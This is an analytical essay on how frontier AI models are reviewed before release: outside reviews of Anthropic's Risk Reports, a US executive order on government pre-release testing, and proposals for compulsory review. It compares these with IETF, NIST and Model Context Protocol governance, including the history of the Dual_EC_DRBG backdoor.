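These conditions are demanding, and Anthropic decides whether a report meets them. Under these rules, METR's reviews of Opus 4.6 would probably have been optional. Anthropic aims for regular, public outside review of its reports, but it describes this as an experiment.

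The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can also ask for an outside review. Anthropic (2026) says the trust gained this power in April 2026, along with the power to approve the company's choice of reviewers. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 Risk Report. He thinks it should do so next time at the latest.

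When an outside review does take place, the procedure is fairly strong. Anthropic must share the report with reviewers within a week of giving it to its board and the trust. It can redact text only where necessary to obey the law or protect its legal rights, so it can't remove a passage merely because it is sensitive. It asks the reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days on the report's information, reasoning, conclusions and redactions. The reviewers must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

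The main weakness is that Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the final decision on the report and on any release that depends on it, can do so before the reviewers have finished. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews completed before the board and the trust consider a report, and that it may later require this. It also promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed, but the outside review requirement applies only to Risk Reports. A new model could therefore be on sale for months before an outsider reviews the case for its safety.

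*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, welcomes the transparency of the Risk Reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Outside review would reduce that reliance if Anthropic used it routinely.

### Grading companies after the fact

Outside organisations can also judge developers without an invitation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators of safety practice. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June, mainly from public documents, and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven academics and policy experts then graded each company in six areas. Anthropic ranked highest with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received an F.

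The companies can't choose the panel or veto its result, and readers can compare the companies with one another, which METR deliberately made difficult in its Frontier Risk Report. But panellists assessing nine companies can't examine each argument as closely as METR did. They also work mostly from what companies choose to disclose, so they would be unlikely to discover that a company had miscounted an answer in an internal survey.

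It is also hard to trace how the panel reached a grade. Each panellist decides how to weight each indicator, and the institute averages the grades and keeps the individual ones confidential. A grade of C could mean that all seven experts thought a company mediocre, or that some gave it an A and others an F. The institute could publish the range of grades for each company without naming who gave them.

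The institute also has its own views. Companies gain credit for answering its survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. These may be reasonable signs of openness, but a company could manage its risks well without doing either.

### Audits under state law

Audits under state law would differ from both of these arrangements. Illinois SB 315 and California's 2026 laws address independent audits, which a state can require or regulate by registering auditors. A developer can't decline a required audit or limit it to the reports it feels confident about. Registration alone lets a state set minimum standards for auditors and remove bad ones, but it doesn't require any company to hire an auditor. Federal proposals to register evaluators have the same limit unless they also require companies to use them.

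An auditor normally checks a company against a fixed standard, such as the law or the company's own published policy. Under its policy, Anthropic voluntarily commissions an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its main procedures. The review explicitly excludes whether the results were good. Such a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had published its Risk Report on time and disclosed every redaction without having any reason to question a survey of 16 employees. A state that wants auditors to examine the safety argument itself would have to include that in their assignment.

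Each law's publication rules determine who receives the full audit report, what the company has to publish and how soon, so they matter to anyone who plans to rely on an audit. If the full report goes only to state officials, they may learn trade secrets that METR couldn't have published, but the public may learn much less than it did from METR's reviews. Anthropic's own policy does not commit it to publishing its yearly compliance review.

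### Whether invited reviewers are too mild

A developer that invites reviewers may choose people who are likely to approve, and the reviewers, like outside testers, may hold back criticism to protect their fees or access. METR takes no fees, but it agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in all three reviews. It may have agreed because the risk really was very low, but three reviews are too few to tell.

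Anthropic tries to answer the objection with its rules for choosing reviewers. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in the company, and its reviewers can't have close personal relationships there. Reviewers should also have reasons to be candid, so Anthropic excludes teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on it and similar companies. That wording is too loose, because a firm that earned 90% of its income from AI developers would still qualify. A limit on the share of income would be easier to check.

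METR's record is better evidence of its independence than the rules are. It publicly said that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate and that the company had miscounted its own survey, which a reviewer that wanted only to please Anthropic would be unlikely to do. METR also disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the March review, so readers can't rule out that a harsher review would have stayed secret. As a partial safeguard, Anthropic let METR say publicly that it was doing the review, so people would have noticed if nothing had appeared. METR wants companies' future pre-publication checks to cover only redactions. For its later Frontier Risk Report, METR says the four participating companies could approve which non-public evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control.

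An invited reviewer may also be milder because it knows more. METR originally had a significant issue with how Anthropic had checked its training tasks for incentives to seek power. It reduced this to a minor issue after Anthropic privately shared more details, including that its automated scan had failed on 4% of the tasks and that staff had looked at those themselves. Barrett and colleagues, whom DeepMind did not choose, could be as harsh as they liked, but they could not find out whether similar explanations existed.

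Reviewers can have both independence and access if someone other than the developer chooses them and guarantees that they see the documents. Anthropic's trust does part of this by approving reviewers, but the company still proposes them. Anthropic recommends going further and says third parties should probably decide which developers have to submit safety arguments and whether those arguments are good enough.

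## Government review of a model before its release

A government is an obvious third party to judge whether a model is safe to release. It doesn't depend on developers for fees, and it may know things that private evaluators don't, such as which software flaws foreign hackers are using. The US government has tested unreleased models under voluntary agreements for about two years. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a more formal but still voluntary review of models with advanced hacking abilities. The order is public, but the framework that explains how the review works is not.

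### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, and its full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 sets up the review. A developer that takes part would go through roughly these steps:

1. The developer asks the government whether a model in development is a "covered frontier model".
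2. Officials assess the model's hacking abilities through a classified benchmarking process.
3. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the defence department, decides whether the model qualifies. The director consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency.
4. If the model qualifies, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
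5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.
6. The developer releases the model to everyone else when it wants to.

The order is slightly unclear about who sets the threshold. It tells three departments (Treasury, War and Homeland Security) to develop the benchmark and threshold, but leaves "such a determination" to the NSA Director. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes this to mean that the director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses that an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body like NIST, makes the final decision. NIST has only a consulting role, through the Secretary of Commerce, and the order doesn't mention CAISI, NIST's testing centre.

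Only hacking abilities count towards the threshold. A model that was exceptionally helpful to someone building a biological weapon but mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered five days would still comply with the order. The period is counted back from the release to trusted partners, not the public release. If a company gave its partners the model a month before everyone else, the government could have it for up to two months before the public did.

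The order doesn't define a trusted partner. It says early access should promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, which suggests that the partners would include organisations such as banks, hospitals and power companies. A bank could use the model to find and fix flaws in its own software before criminals had access to the model. A company that doesn't get early access has no published criteria to cite.

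Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits only what officials can do under that section. They keep their powers under other laws, and Congress can still require a licence. A later clause says the order gives nobody a right they can enforce against the government in court.

The order doesn't require the government to give the developer a decision, publish its findings or explain itself if it finds nothing wrong. It also doesn't specify what should happen if the evaluators find something alarming on day 29.

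### How 90 days became 30

OpenAI and Anthropic were the first companies to let the government test their models, under agreements they made during the Biden administration. By May 2026, CAISI had reportedly completed dozens of evaluations, some on unreleased models (SiliconANGLE, 2026). That month it signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a Trump administration that had wanted rapid innovation without guardrails.

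The White House was already discussing a formal review. The Next Web reports that an early draft of the order proposed a 90-day review, and that Trump cancelled a signing ceremony on 21 May because he worried that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology". He signed the 30-day version 12 days later. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) says several prominent technology executives had reportedly objected to the draft. Trump said only that he "didn't like certain aspects of it".

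The Next Web also describes the 90-day review as mandatory, which is doubtful. SiliconANGLE, relaying Politico's account, says the draft "called on" developers to provide their models, which sounds like a request. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) includes an editor's note that the signed text is nearly identical to a draft Politico published on 22 May. The companies may therefore have won a shorter version of a review that was never mandatory.

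None of this drafting included a public comment round. An executive order doesn't require one, but the executives who objected in May influenced the text, and nobody else had an equivalent opportunity.

### The restrictions of June 2026

The government soon showed that it could keep a model off the market without a licensing system. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with extra safeguards against misuse. Three days later, the Commerce Department put both models under export controls, according to the Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos*. The controls barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using the models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic disputed the order but had to take the models offline.

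An export control is a crude way to do this. Its stated purpose is to keep a product from foreigners, but an online service often can't tell which users are foreign, so a ban on foreign users can become a ban on everyone. The restriction also came after the release, so customers lost a product they had already begun to use.

OpenAI had a different experience with GPT-5.6 later that month and agreed to a limited release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who said OpenAI had been working with the administration since before the action against Anthropic, and that the White House had previewed the model's abilities. Tom's Hardware cites a source who said Washington had warned the company not to release the model without approval.

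Sam Altman told his staff that this was "not our preferred long term model". In public he said thorough safety testing was reasonable, but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT-5.6 as US seeks early access*, published by teiss, quotes this along with OpenAI's explanation that it saw the limited release as the best route to wider availability within weeks.

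His objection is serious. A government that chooses a model's early customers can favour its political friends or punish a company that has criticised it, and outsiders would struggle to detect either. But OpenAI also accepted the request, which shows how little "voluntary" can mean. A company that has just seen a rival lose two models in a week will probably agree to a review even if the order doesn't require it.

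### The framework that only some companies have seen

The order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design the review with developers. The White House said on 3 August that it had met the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it.

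The next day, officials went over the framework with staff from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Nvidia staff also took part, and the participants discussed open-source models, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the White House didn't plan to publish the framework. Researchers, US allies and companies that weren't invited did not know what it said and could not tell whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner.

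Even the invited companies seem to have left with basic questions. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) lists several: how to approach the government, how long a review would take, what the government hoped to learn, and who would have access to the models. The framework also relied on terms such as "state of the art" without defining them. A comment period would normally expose gaps like these, because people who must comply with a text quickly notice what it leaves unclear.

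On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The signatories ranged from the progressive Center for American Progress to the free-market Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions, but wanted to see the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. CBS News (2026) found that the framework was still unpublished the next day.

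In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing its safety reports on particular models. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a Spanish version of an Associated Press story, describes this and several other problems at the centre. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

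The administration has been more open about the accord on internal controls and audits that six companies signed in September. The White House published target dates after meeting with the companies on 3 December, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies are to hire an external auditor and form an internal monitoring team by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Each will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by that later date.

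These dates let outsiders check whether the companies keep their promises, but they don't show how the government tests a model. No public version of the framework appears to have come out by early December. A more general document may come in early February 2027, when the administration's new Super Intelligence Force is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says this group will also hear from consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations.

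### What is known about Astra's review

GPT-6 Astra was an early and important case for the new process because OpenAI rated the model's hacking abilities "Critical", the highest level in its safety policy. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that Altman confirmed the review and called it a "productive process". He said it was voluntary but that "we of course did it."

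The public knows little else about the government's review. In his remarks, Altman didn't say how long the government had the model, who tested it, or what they found. OpenAI's long account of Astra's safeguards, published two days before the release, doesn't mention the review.

Officials briefed companies on the framework on 4 August, and OpenAI released Astra 30 days later, on 3 September. If the review began after the framework was finished and lasted the full 30 days, it would have taken up that whole period and left no time for trusted partners to have the model first. The review was probably shorter, or it began before the framework was ready. The second explanation fits OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, which says the government was already testing models while it worked on the framework.

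Outsiders also cannot tell what the review changed. OpenAI delayed Astra and limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The company attributes these decisions to its own safety policy, and a White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay. The government may have found nothing to add, asked for one of the restrictions, or found a problem that OpenAI fixed without announcing it. The public learned more about the improvised intervention over GPT-5.6, mostly through leaks, than about the formal review that followed it.

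A half-page notice would help. It could give the dates of the review, the version tested, the agencies involved, and whether the developer changed anything as a result, without revealing anything useful to a hacker.

### The cases for secrecy and for publication

The case for secrecy is stronger than many of its critics acknowledge. The White House declined to comment when Axios asked about the decision not to publish, so the arguments for it come mainly from the order and from what evaluators have learned elsewhere.

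A test loses value once developers can see it, because they might train a model on the questions, either deliberately or by using internet data that contains them. A high score then wouldn't show much. OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had been trained on the material, so it built a private version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. If the threshold for review is also public, a developer could try to avoid review by making its model score just below it.

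The results themselves can be dangerous to publish. During that private test, Astra found and used two flaws that the software's maintainers didn't know about. A government report detailing such a finding before the maintainers fixed the flaws would help attackers. Companies may also share more with officials who promise confidentiality, and the order explicitly provides for confidentiality. Officials can also revise a secret threshold quickly as models improve, but might hesitate to keep changing a public one.

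These arguments justify keeping the test secret, and perhaps the threshold, but not the procedure. The government could publish when the 30 days begin, what a developer must provide, who does the testing, and what sort of answer the developer receives, without revealing the test or the threshold. The 28 organisations asked for roughly this.

Publication would also help companies that weren't at the August meetings. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. These developers arguably need the rules most, because they can't do what Anthropic did and withdraw a model if the government objects after its release. Nvidia's presence only partly answers the complaint, because such a large company can hardly speak for small laboratories.

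Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* compares the review with drug approval, vehicle safety and environmental permits, which all involve some mix of published criteria, public comment and records that courts or journalists can later examine. The comparison is a little unfair because those systems, unlike the AI review, are compulsory. But after what happened in June, a developer might reasonably treat the framework as a rule, and it would be hard to follow or criticise without reading it.

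Congress also needs the framework. Its members are considering bills that would make review compulsory, and they could learn a lot from how the voluntary version has worked.

The administration should publish the procedure and keep the test questions, the detailed results and probably the exact threshold secret. It could also let a few cleared outsiders examine the secret parts.

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed that the defence department appoint federally funded research centres as independent assessors of the government's evaluation standards. Outside organisations run these centres mainly or entirely for federal agencies. MIT runs Lincoln Laboratory, for example, and Carnegie Mellon runs the Software Engineering Institute. The centres already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they wouldn't need money from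 the developers whose models they assessed. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners.

This would make the centres independent of the AI companies, but not of the government. The federation notes that the centres already work with the agencies the order puts in charge of benchmarking. A centre that relies on defence department contracts may hesitate to report that the NSA's threshold is wrong. It could still catch technical errors that nobody outside the NSA can currently look for, and the proposal needs no new law or institution.

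### Proposals for compulsory review

OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that the federal government has abilities no company can copy, including access to classified intelligence and weapons expertise. Under the plan, CAISI would have to evaluate the most advanced models before their release. In September 2026, the company urged Congress to pass mandatory rules before adjourning, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

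Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model, with information about its training, safety tests and planned use, before first releasing it or after substantially changing it. Unlike the executive order, the bill covers chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as cyberattacks.

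The table compares the order with these two proposals.

| | Executive Order 14409 | OpenAI's plan | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the test public? | No; the benchmark is classified | A civilian agency would run it, so parts could be | Probably not, since the NSA would run it |
| Who may object? | A developer can decline to take part; outsiders have no formal role | The evaluator, but only as advice | The NSA, through its recommendations |
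| What happens when time runs out? | The developer may release the model | The developer may release the model | The developer may release the model |
| Who can block a release? | Nobody, under the order itself | Not the evaluator | In effect the NSA, if it finishes in time |

The choice of agency largely determines how much the public will see. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, argues that the way to keep testing from becoming a licensing regime is to give it to a civilian agency that works mainly with unclassified material. Gottheimer prefers the government to private evaluators because, he argues, they lack its capacity and security clearances. Both points are sensible, and together they suggest that CAISI could run the ordinary tests and publish summaries, while the NSA could add the few tests that depend on secret intelligence.

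The American AI Security Act would give the public a limited chance to comment. The bill requires the Commerce Department to write regulations, which would go through notice and comment unless the military exemption applied. A university group could therefore comment on the definition of a covered model, but not on a particular model, which it would not be able to see.

The bill gives the NSA more power than the order does, because a developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model. A way to challenge those recommendations is therefore important, since an agency that will be blamed for a disaster but gets no credit for a useful product has a reason to ask for too much.

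A draft bill from Anthropic involves a court order. If the government needed one to stop a release, it would have to explain its reasons to a judge who had neither built nor tested the model, and the developer could respond. But few judges understand these systems, and hearings take time. The procedure would suit the rare cases when a developer and an agency disagree about a severe risk, but it would be a poor way to handle every release.

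In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology objects that under OpenAI's plan, the evaluator can't block a release and developers may go ahead if CAISI runs out of time. The requirement would therefore depend on CAISI having enough staff to finish its reviews in time. The institute also questions the plan's reliance on private assessors, who would have to build a new industry. It suggests that government assessment might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five leading developers.

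OpenAI has an obvious interest in a review that can't block a release, so the proposal's clause on deadlines deserves close reading and may matter more than the word "mandatory". The review could still be useful, because officials who found a serious problem could warn the public or use another legal power.

### When a review deadline passes

All three schemes let a developer release a model if the government doesn't finish reviewing it in time, so the number of reviewers can matter as much as their legal powers.

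In a hypothetical case, developers submit eight models each quarter, and each review occupies one team for 25 working days, for a total of 200 team-days. A quarter has about 63 working days after holidays, so three teams provide 189 team-days and four provide 252. The government therefore needs four teams. With three, it would fall 11 team-days behind every quarter and fail to review about two of the 32 models submitted in a year.

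Four teams would be enough only if the models arrived at regular intervals, but companies often release models within days of each other to avoid being overshadowed. If five models arrived on the same day, four teams would finish their reviews on working day 25, and the fifth review would run from working day 26 to working day 50. The American AI Security Act allows 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30, or about 42 working days in total. The fifth developer could therefore release its model 8 working days before the review was complete.

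Even without a queue, a review of 25 working days would take 35 calendar days, and the executive order allows 30. To meet that limit, the reviewers would have to use larger teams, start on an earlier version of the model or leave out some of the tests.

CAISI doesn't look ready for work on this scale. According to the Associated Press story, it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. If it spent all of it on the 32 models in the example, it would have $312,500 for each and nothing left for its guidelines. The centre has lost staff and has no permanent head. It dismissed one director within days of hiring him in April, and the next resigned after a few months.

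CAISI's independence is uncertain. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report that a White House directive in June restricted the centre's work. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that a White House office had asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear political staff could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president might bring the centre more money and attention.

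There is a good reason to let a developer release its model if the reviewing agency misses its deadline. If a missed deadline counted as a refusal, the agency could block a release indefinitely by doing nothing, without giving a reason that anyone could challenge. Officials can also cite a firm deadline when they ask for more staff. But the rule gives developers an incentive to answer questions slowly or to submit models when reviewers are busiest.

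A law could remove most of these incentives with a few changes:

- The time limit starts only when the developer has supplied the final version of the model and all the required documents.
- If the developer takes a week to answer an important question, the reviewers get an extra week.
- If the government still misses the deadline, the developer may release the model to a limited group of customers first and to everyone a few weeks later.
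- The agency announces publicly that it did not complete the review.

The last change would take almost no effort. Without it, a customer might assume that the government had tested the model and found it safe, even though the review was unfinished.

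## How volunteer bodies, AI companies and governments differ

The IETF uses public mailing lists, while outsiders don't know who took part in the government's review of GPT-6 Astra or how long it lasted. An engineer used to the IETF would find that review very strange, and an intelligence official would probably find the IETF just as strange. People from both backgrounds now work on AI alongside company staff, and they bring different assumptions about how to reach a decision.

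| What a participant notices | IETF | AI company deciding on a release | US government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom you speak for | Yourself, though an employer often pays for your time | Your employer, or your own firm under contract | Your agency |
| Where the argument takes place | Public mailing lists and meetings | Internal documents and private channels | Inside agencies, and in public if they open a comment round |
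| What counts as agreement | Rough consensus | A decision by senior executives | Approval by the responsible official |
| Who may say no | Area directors, within limits | Executives, and sometimes a board | The responsible official, and sometimes a court |
| How long it takes | Often more than three years for a document | Days or weeks for most outside tests | Months or years for guidance; up to 30 days for a model |
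| What stays secret | Very little | Almost everything, unless the company publishes it | Classified material and much internal discussion |

### How each side explains itself

*A Mission Statement for the IETF* (Alvestrand, 2004) sets out the volunteers' view. Any interested person can take part, find out what a group is deciding and speak about it. The IETF is organised around individuals rather than companies, governments or interest groups, because it has found that its process works best that way. It stresses that its standards are voluntary and that it does not control or patrol the internet. A standard only tells people how to do something they have already chosen to do.

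The best-known summary comes from David Clark of MIT, who told an IETF meeting in July 1992: "We reject: kings, presidents and voting. We believe in: rough consensus and running code." Resnick notes that almost every participant knows the line. "Running code" means that a working program counts for more than an elegant plan. One example of "kings" Clark had in mind was the Internet Architecture Board, which had angered many engineers a few weeks earlier by backing a rival group's protocol as the basis for the next version of the Internet Protocol.

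Clark was less one-sided than the slogan suggests. In the same talk, he acknowledged that a closed process makes progress while an open one lets everyone be heard, and that a slow process leaves time to think.

AI companies give their leaders the final say. Under Anthropic's scaling policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on a release that depends on a Risk Report. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal advisory group made recommendations and the company's leaders decided. The companies argue that someone has to be accountable for the product, and that the evidence includes trade secrets and material that could help an attacker.

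Governments justify secrecy by the damage that disclosure would do. Under Executive Order 13526, which has governed classification since 2009, US officials may classify information only if they can identify or describe the harm to national security that its release could reasonably be expected to cause. They may not classify it to hide a mistake, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. These limits are sensible, but outsiders can hardly tell whether officials have followed them without seeing the document.

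### Who pays the volunteers

IETF participants don't formally represent their employers, but most of those who write standards have an employer with an interest in the result. For example, Alvestrand gave his address as Cisco Systems, a large maker of network equipment, in the document that puts people before companies. A 1995 magazine passage reproduced by Elon University gives a more flattering picture of the IETF, interpreting Clark's slogan as a refusal to let caucusing, lobbying or charismatic leaders set the direction.

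*Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (McQuistin et al., 2021) covers 8,711 RFCs, 4,512 authors and 2.4 million emails. By 2020, the ten most common employers accounted for roughly a third of RFC authors. That share is high for a body anyone can join, but frontier AI is much more concentrated, with about five companies in the lead.

Anyone can join an IETF mailing list for free, but an area director's work takes up much of the week, and few people can do it without an employer's support. The IETF's own money comes from meeting fees, corporate sponsors and the Internet Society, which gets most of its income from registrations of .org internet addresses. That income gives the IETF some independence from the companies whose products it standardises, but it doesn't pay for participants' time, such as the three years a charity's engineer might spend on a draft.

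Volunteers can be sincere even when a company employs them. An engineer employed by Cisco can still lose an argument to a student with a better test result, and the archive will show it. Employment probably mainly affects which arguments people make at all, because making them takes time.

The IETF is also slow. McQuistin and colleagues found that the median time from first draft to publication rose from about 470 days in 2001 to about 1,170 days in 2020, partly because protocols had become more complex. The compulsory waiting periods add up to about a month, so nearly all of this time goes to writing, arguing and waiting for busy people. By this measure, the AI Preferences group's first deadline, less than eight months after the group started, was unrealistic.

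Alvestrand warned in 2004 that "documents delivered a year after core decisions have been taken are far less useful". Several generations of frontier models come out in the time the IETF takes to produce a typical document.

### Dual_EC_DRBG and the limits of public comment

A government body can publish a draft, receive a correct objection and still approve a bad standard. NIST did this in June 2006, when it included a method called Dual_EC_DRBG in SP 800-90, its guide to generating random numbers. An attacker who can predict these numbers can work out the secret keys used in encryption.

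The method uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q, and a secret number s that changes each round. It works roughly like this:

1. The generator multiplies Q by s and outputs most of the digits of the result.
2. It multiplies P by s to get the next secret number.
3. Suppose an attacker knows a number d such that P = dQ. The attacker guesses the missing digits, which takes about 65,000 attempts, and so recovers sQ.
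4. The attacker multiplies sQ by d. Since d × sQ = s × dQ = sP, this gives the next secret number and therefore all later output.

Nobody can feasibly work out d from P and Q alone, but whoever chose Q could have done so in a way that let them know d. NIST did not explain where Q came from. The NSA had promoted the method and supplied the points.

In 2004, John Kelsey of NIST asked an engineer who had worked on the method how Q had been generated. The engineer replied, in an email that later became public, that the NSA had rejected the idea of generating Q in a way others could check, and that he had not been allowed to discuss this publicly.

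Outside cryptographers raised a different problem in early 2006, before NIST published the guide. Kristian Gjøsteen, and then Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko, showed that the output was not quite random. In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft described the possible back door in a short conference talk, but were careful not to accuse anyone of putting it there on purpose. Bruce Schneier brought the warning to a wider audience that November and advised people not to use the method.

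NIST left the method in the guide for more than seven years after that. It advised against using it only in September 2013, after newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested the NSA had deliberately weakened a standard. NIST removed the method when it revised the guide in June 2015. That December, Juniper Networks disclosed unauthorised code in its firewalls. Researchers found that intruders had replaced Juniper's own Q with a different one, so the weakness was useful to people other than the agency that had promoted the method.

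Public comment had partly worked, because outsiders could read the mathematics and found the flaw. But nobody at NIST had to answer them. In the IETF, a chair who ignored a question about the origin of Q would have faced it again at the last call and on appeal. That would probably have delayed the method, though a determined working group can carry on despite repeated questions.

NIST's outside advisory committee asked seven experts, including the internet pioneer Vint Cerf and the cryptographer Ron Rivest, to examine what had gone wrong. Their recommendations, reported in July 2014, included hiring more cryptographers so that NIST could assess the NSA's advice for itself and reject it when necessary.

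NIST then rewrote its procedures in NISTIR 7977, which it published in March 2016 after two public drafts. It committed to principles including openness, transparency, balance and technical merit. It also promised to seek public comment on its cryptographic standards and to explain how it had dealt with the comments.

NISTIR 7977 covers cryptography, not AI. NIST didn't plan to publish the comments on its draft guide to AI benchmarks, and it co-wrote its October 2026 incident practices with the NSA without a visible round of public comment. Neither text shows any sign of a hidden weakness, and both are much easier to understand than an elliptic curve. Still, NISTIR 7977 gives NIST a tested procedure for restoring trust in documents it writes with an intelligence agency's help, and NIST could extend it to AI without much effort.

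### The Model Context Protocol

Companies and volunteers have worked together more successfully on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI applications to connect to outside tools and data. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024. By December 2025, developers were downloading its software kits more than 97 million times a month, according to Model Context Protocol (2025). Anthropic then donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation fund that Anthropic co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block.

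The Agentic AI Foundation's board decides on budgets, members and new projects. Each project keeps control of its technical direction, so foundation members do not decide what goes into the Model Context Protocol (MCP). According to the MCP announcement, "little changes" for the protocol. The foundation had 146 members by February 2026, including Huawei and JPMorgan Chase, and its board chair came from Amazon Web Services (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

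Maintainers run the Model Context Protocol (MCP) under rules first introduced in July 2025 and modelled on open-source projects such as Python and Rust (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Each maintainer looks after a particular part of the project. Core maintainers decide on changes to the protocol and can overrule the maintainers by majority vote. Two lead maintainers can veto anything, and the governance page gives their role the half-joking open-source title "Benevolent Dictator for Life". Both the vote and the veto conflict with Clark's slogan, which rejects kings and voting. The project considered electing its leaders but rejected the idea as slow and disruptive (Model Context Protocol).

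As in the IETF, membership belongs to individuals, and no company has a reserved seat. One reason given in the founding proposal is to prevent capture by a single organisation (Model Context Protocol). The rule hasn't produced much variety. Both lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, work for Anthropic (Agentic AI Foundation, *Maintainer Roundtable at AGNTCon*; Model Context Protocol, 2026). So do two of the six other core maintainers, Peter Alexander and Paul Carleton (Model Context Protocol, *January MCP Core Maintainer Update*, 2026; Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). The other four work for Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI; *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) lists the last three companies. Nobody in the group comes from a university, a public body or a consumer organisation.

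Only a lead maintainer can propose a change to the governance rules, and two thirds of the core maintainers must approve it after a comment period of at least five days. The core group has eight members, including the leads, so a change needs six votes. Four of the eight work for Anthropic, so neither they nor the other four can change the rules alone. The other four also can't put a change to a vote, because all the leads are Anthropic employees.

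Some checks limit this power. The leads are expected to explain their reasoning in public, so a veto that obviously favoured Anthropic would be embarrassing. The licence also lets anyone copy the specification and develop a rival version, which OpenAI, Google and Microsoft could certainly afford to do. Panellists at an Amsterdam roundtable, which the foundation reported on in October 2026, credited MCP's success partly to a neutral place where competitors could exchange information.

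Changes begin as a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), which anyone may write. Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines* describe the procedure as it stood in November 2026:

1. The author takes the idea to the working group for that area and tries to win its agreement.
2. If the working group agrees to sponsor the proposal, a named sponsor guides it through review. A proposal that finds no sponsor in 180 days becomes "dormant", though the author can revive it later.
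3. The author supplies a working prototype. Pseudocode or a design document isn't enough.
4. The core maintainers, who meet every two weeks, accept the proposal, reject it or return it with specific feedback.
5. For an accepted change to the protocol's behaviour, someone writes a test that shows whether software follows it. The proposal becomes final only when the reference software passes.

The third and fifth steps make "running code" a formal requirement, which is stricter than the IETF's usual practice. The first two steps are less open than the IETF's process. Anyone can post an Internet-Draft without permission, but an MCP author outside the project's GitHub organisation has to ask the sponsor or a group leader to open the formal request.

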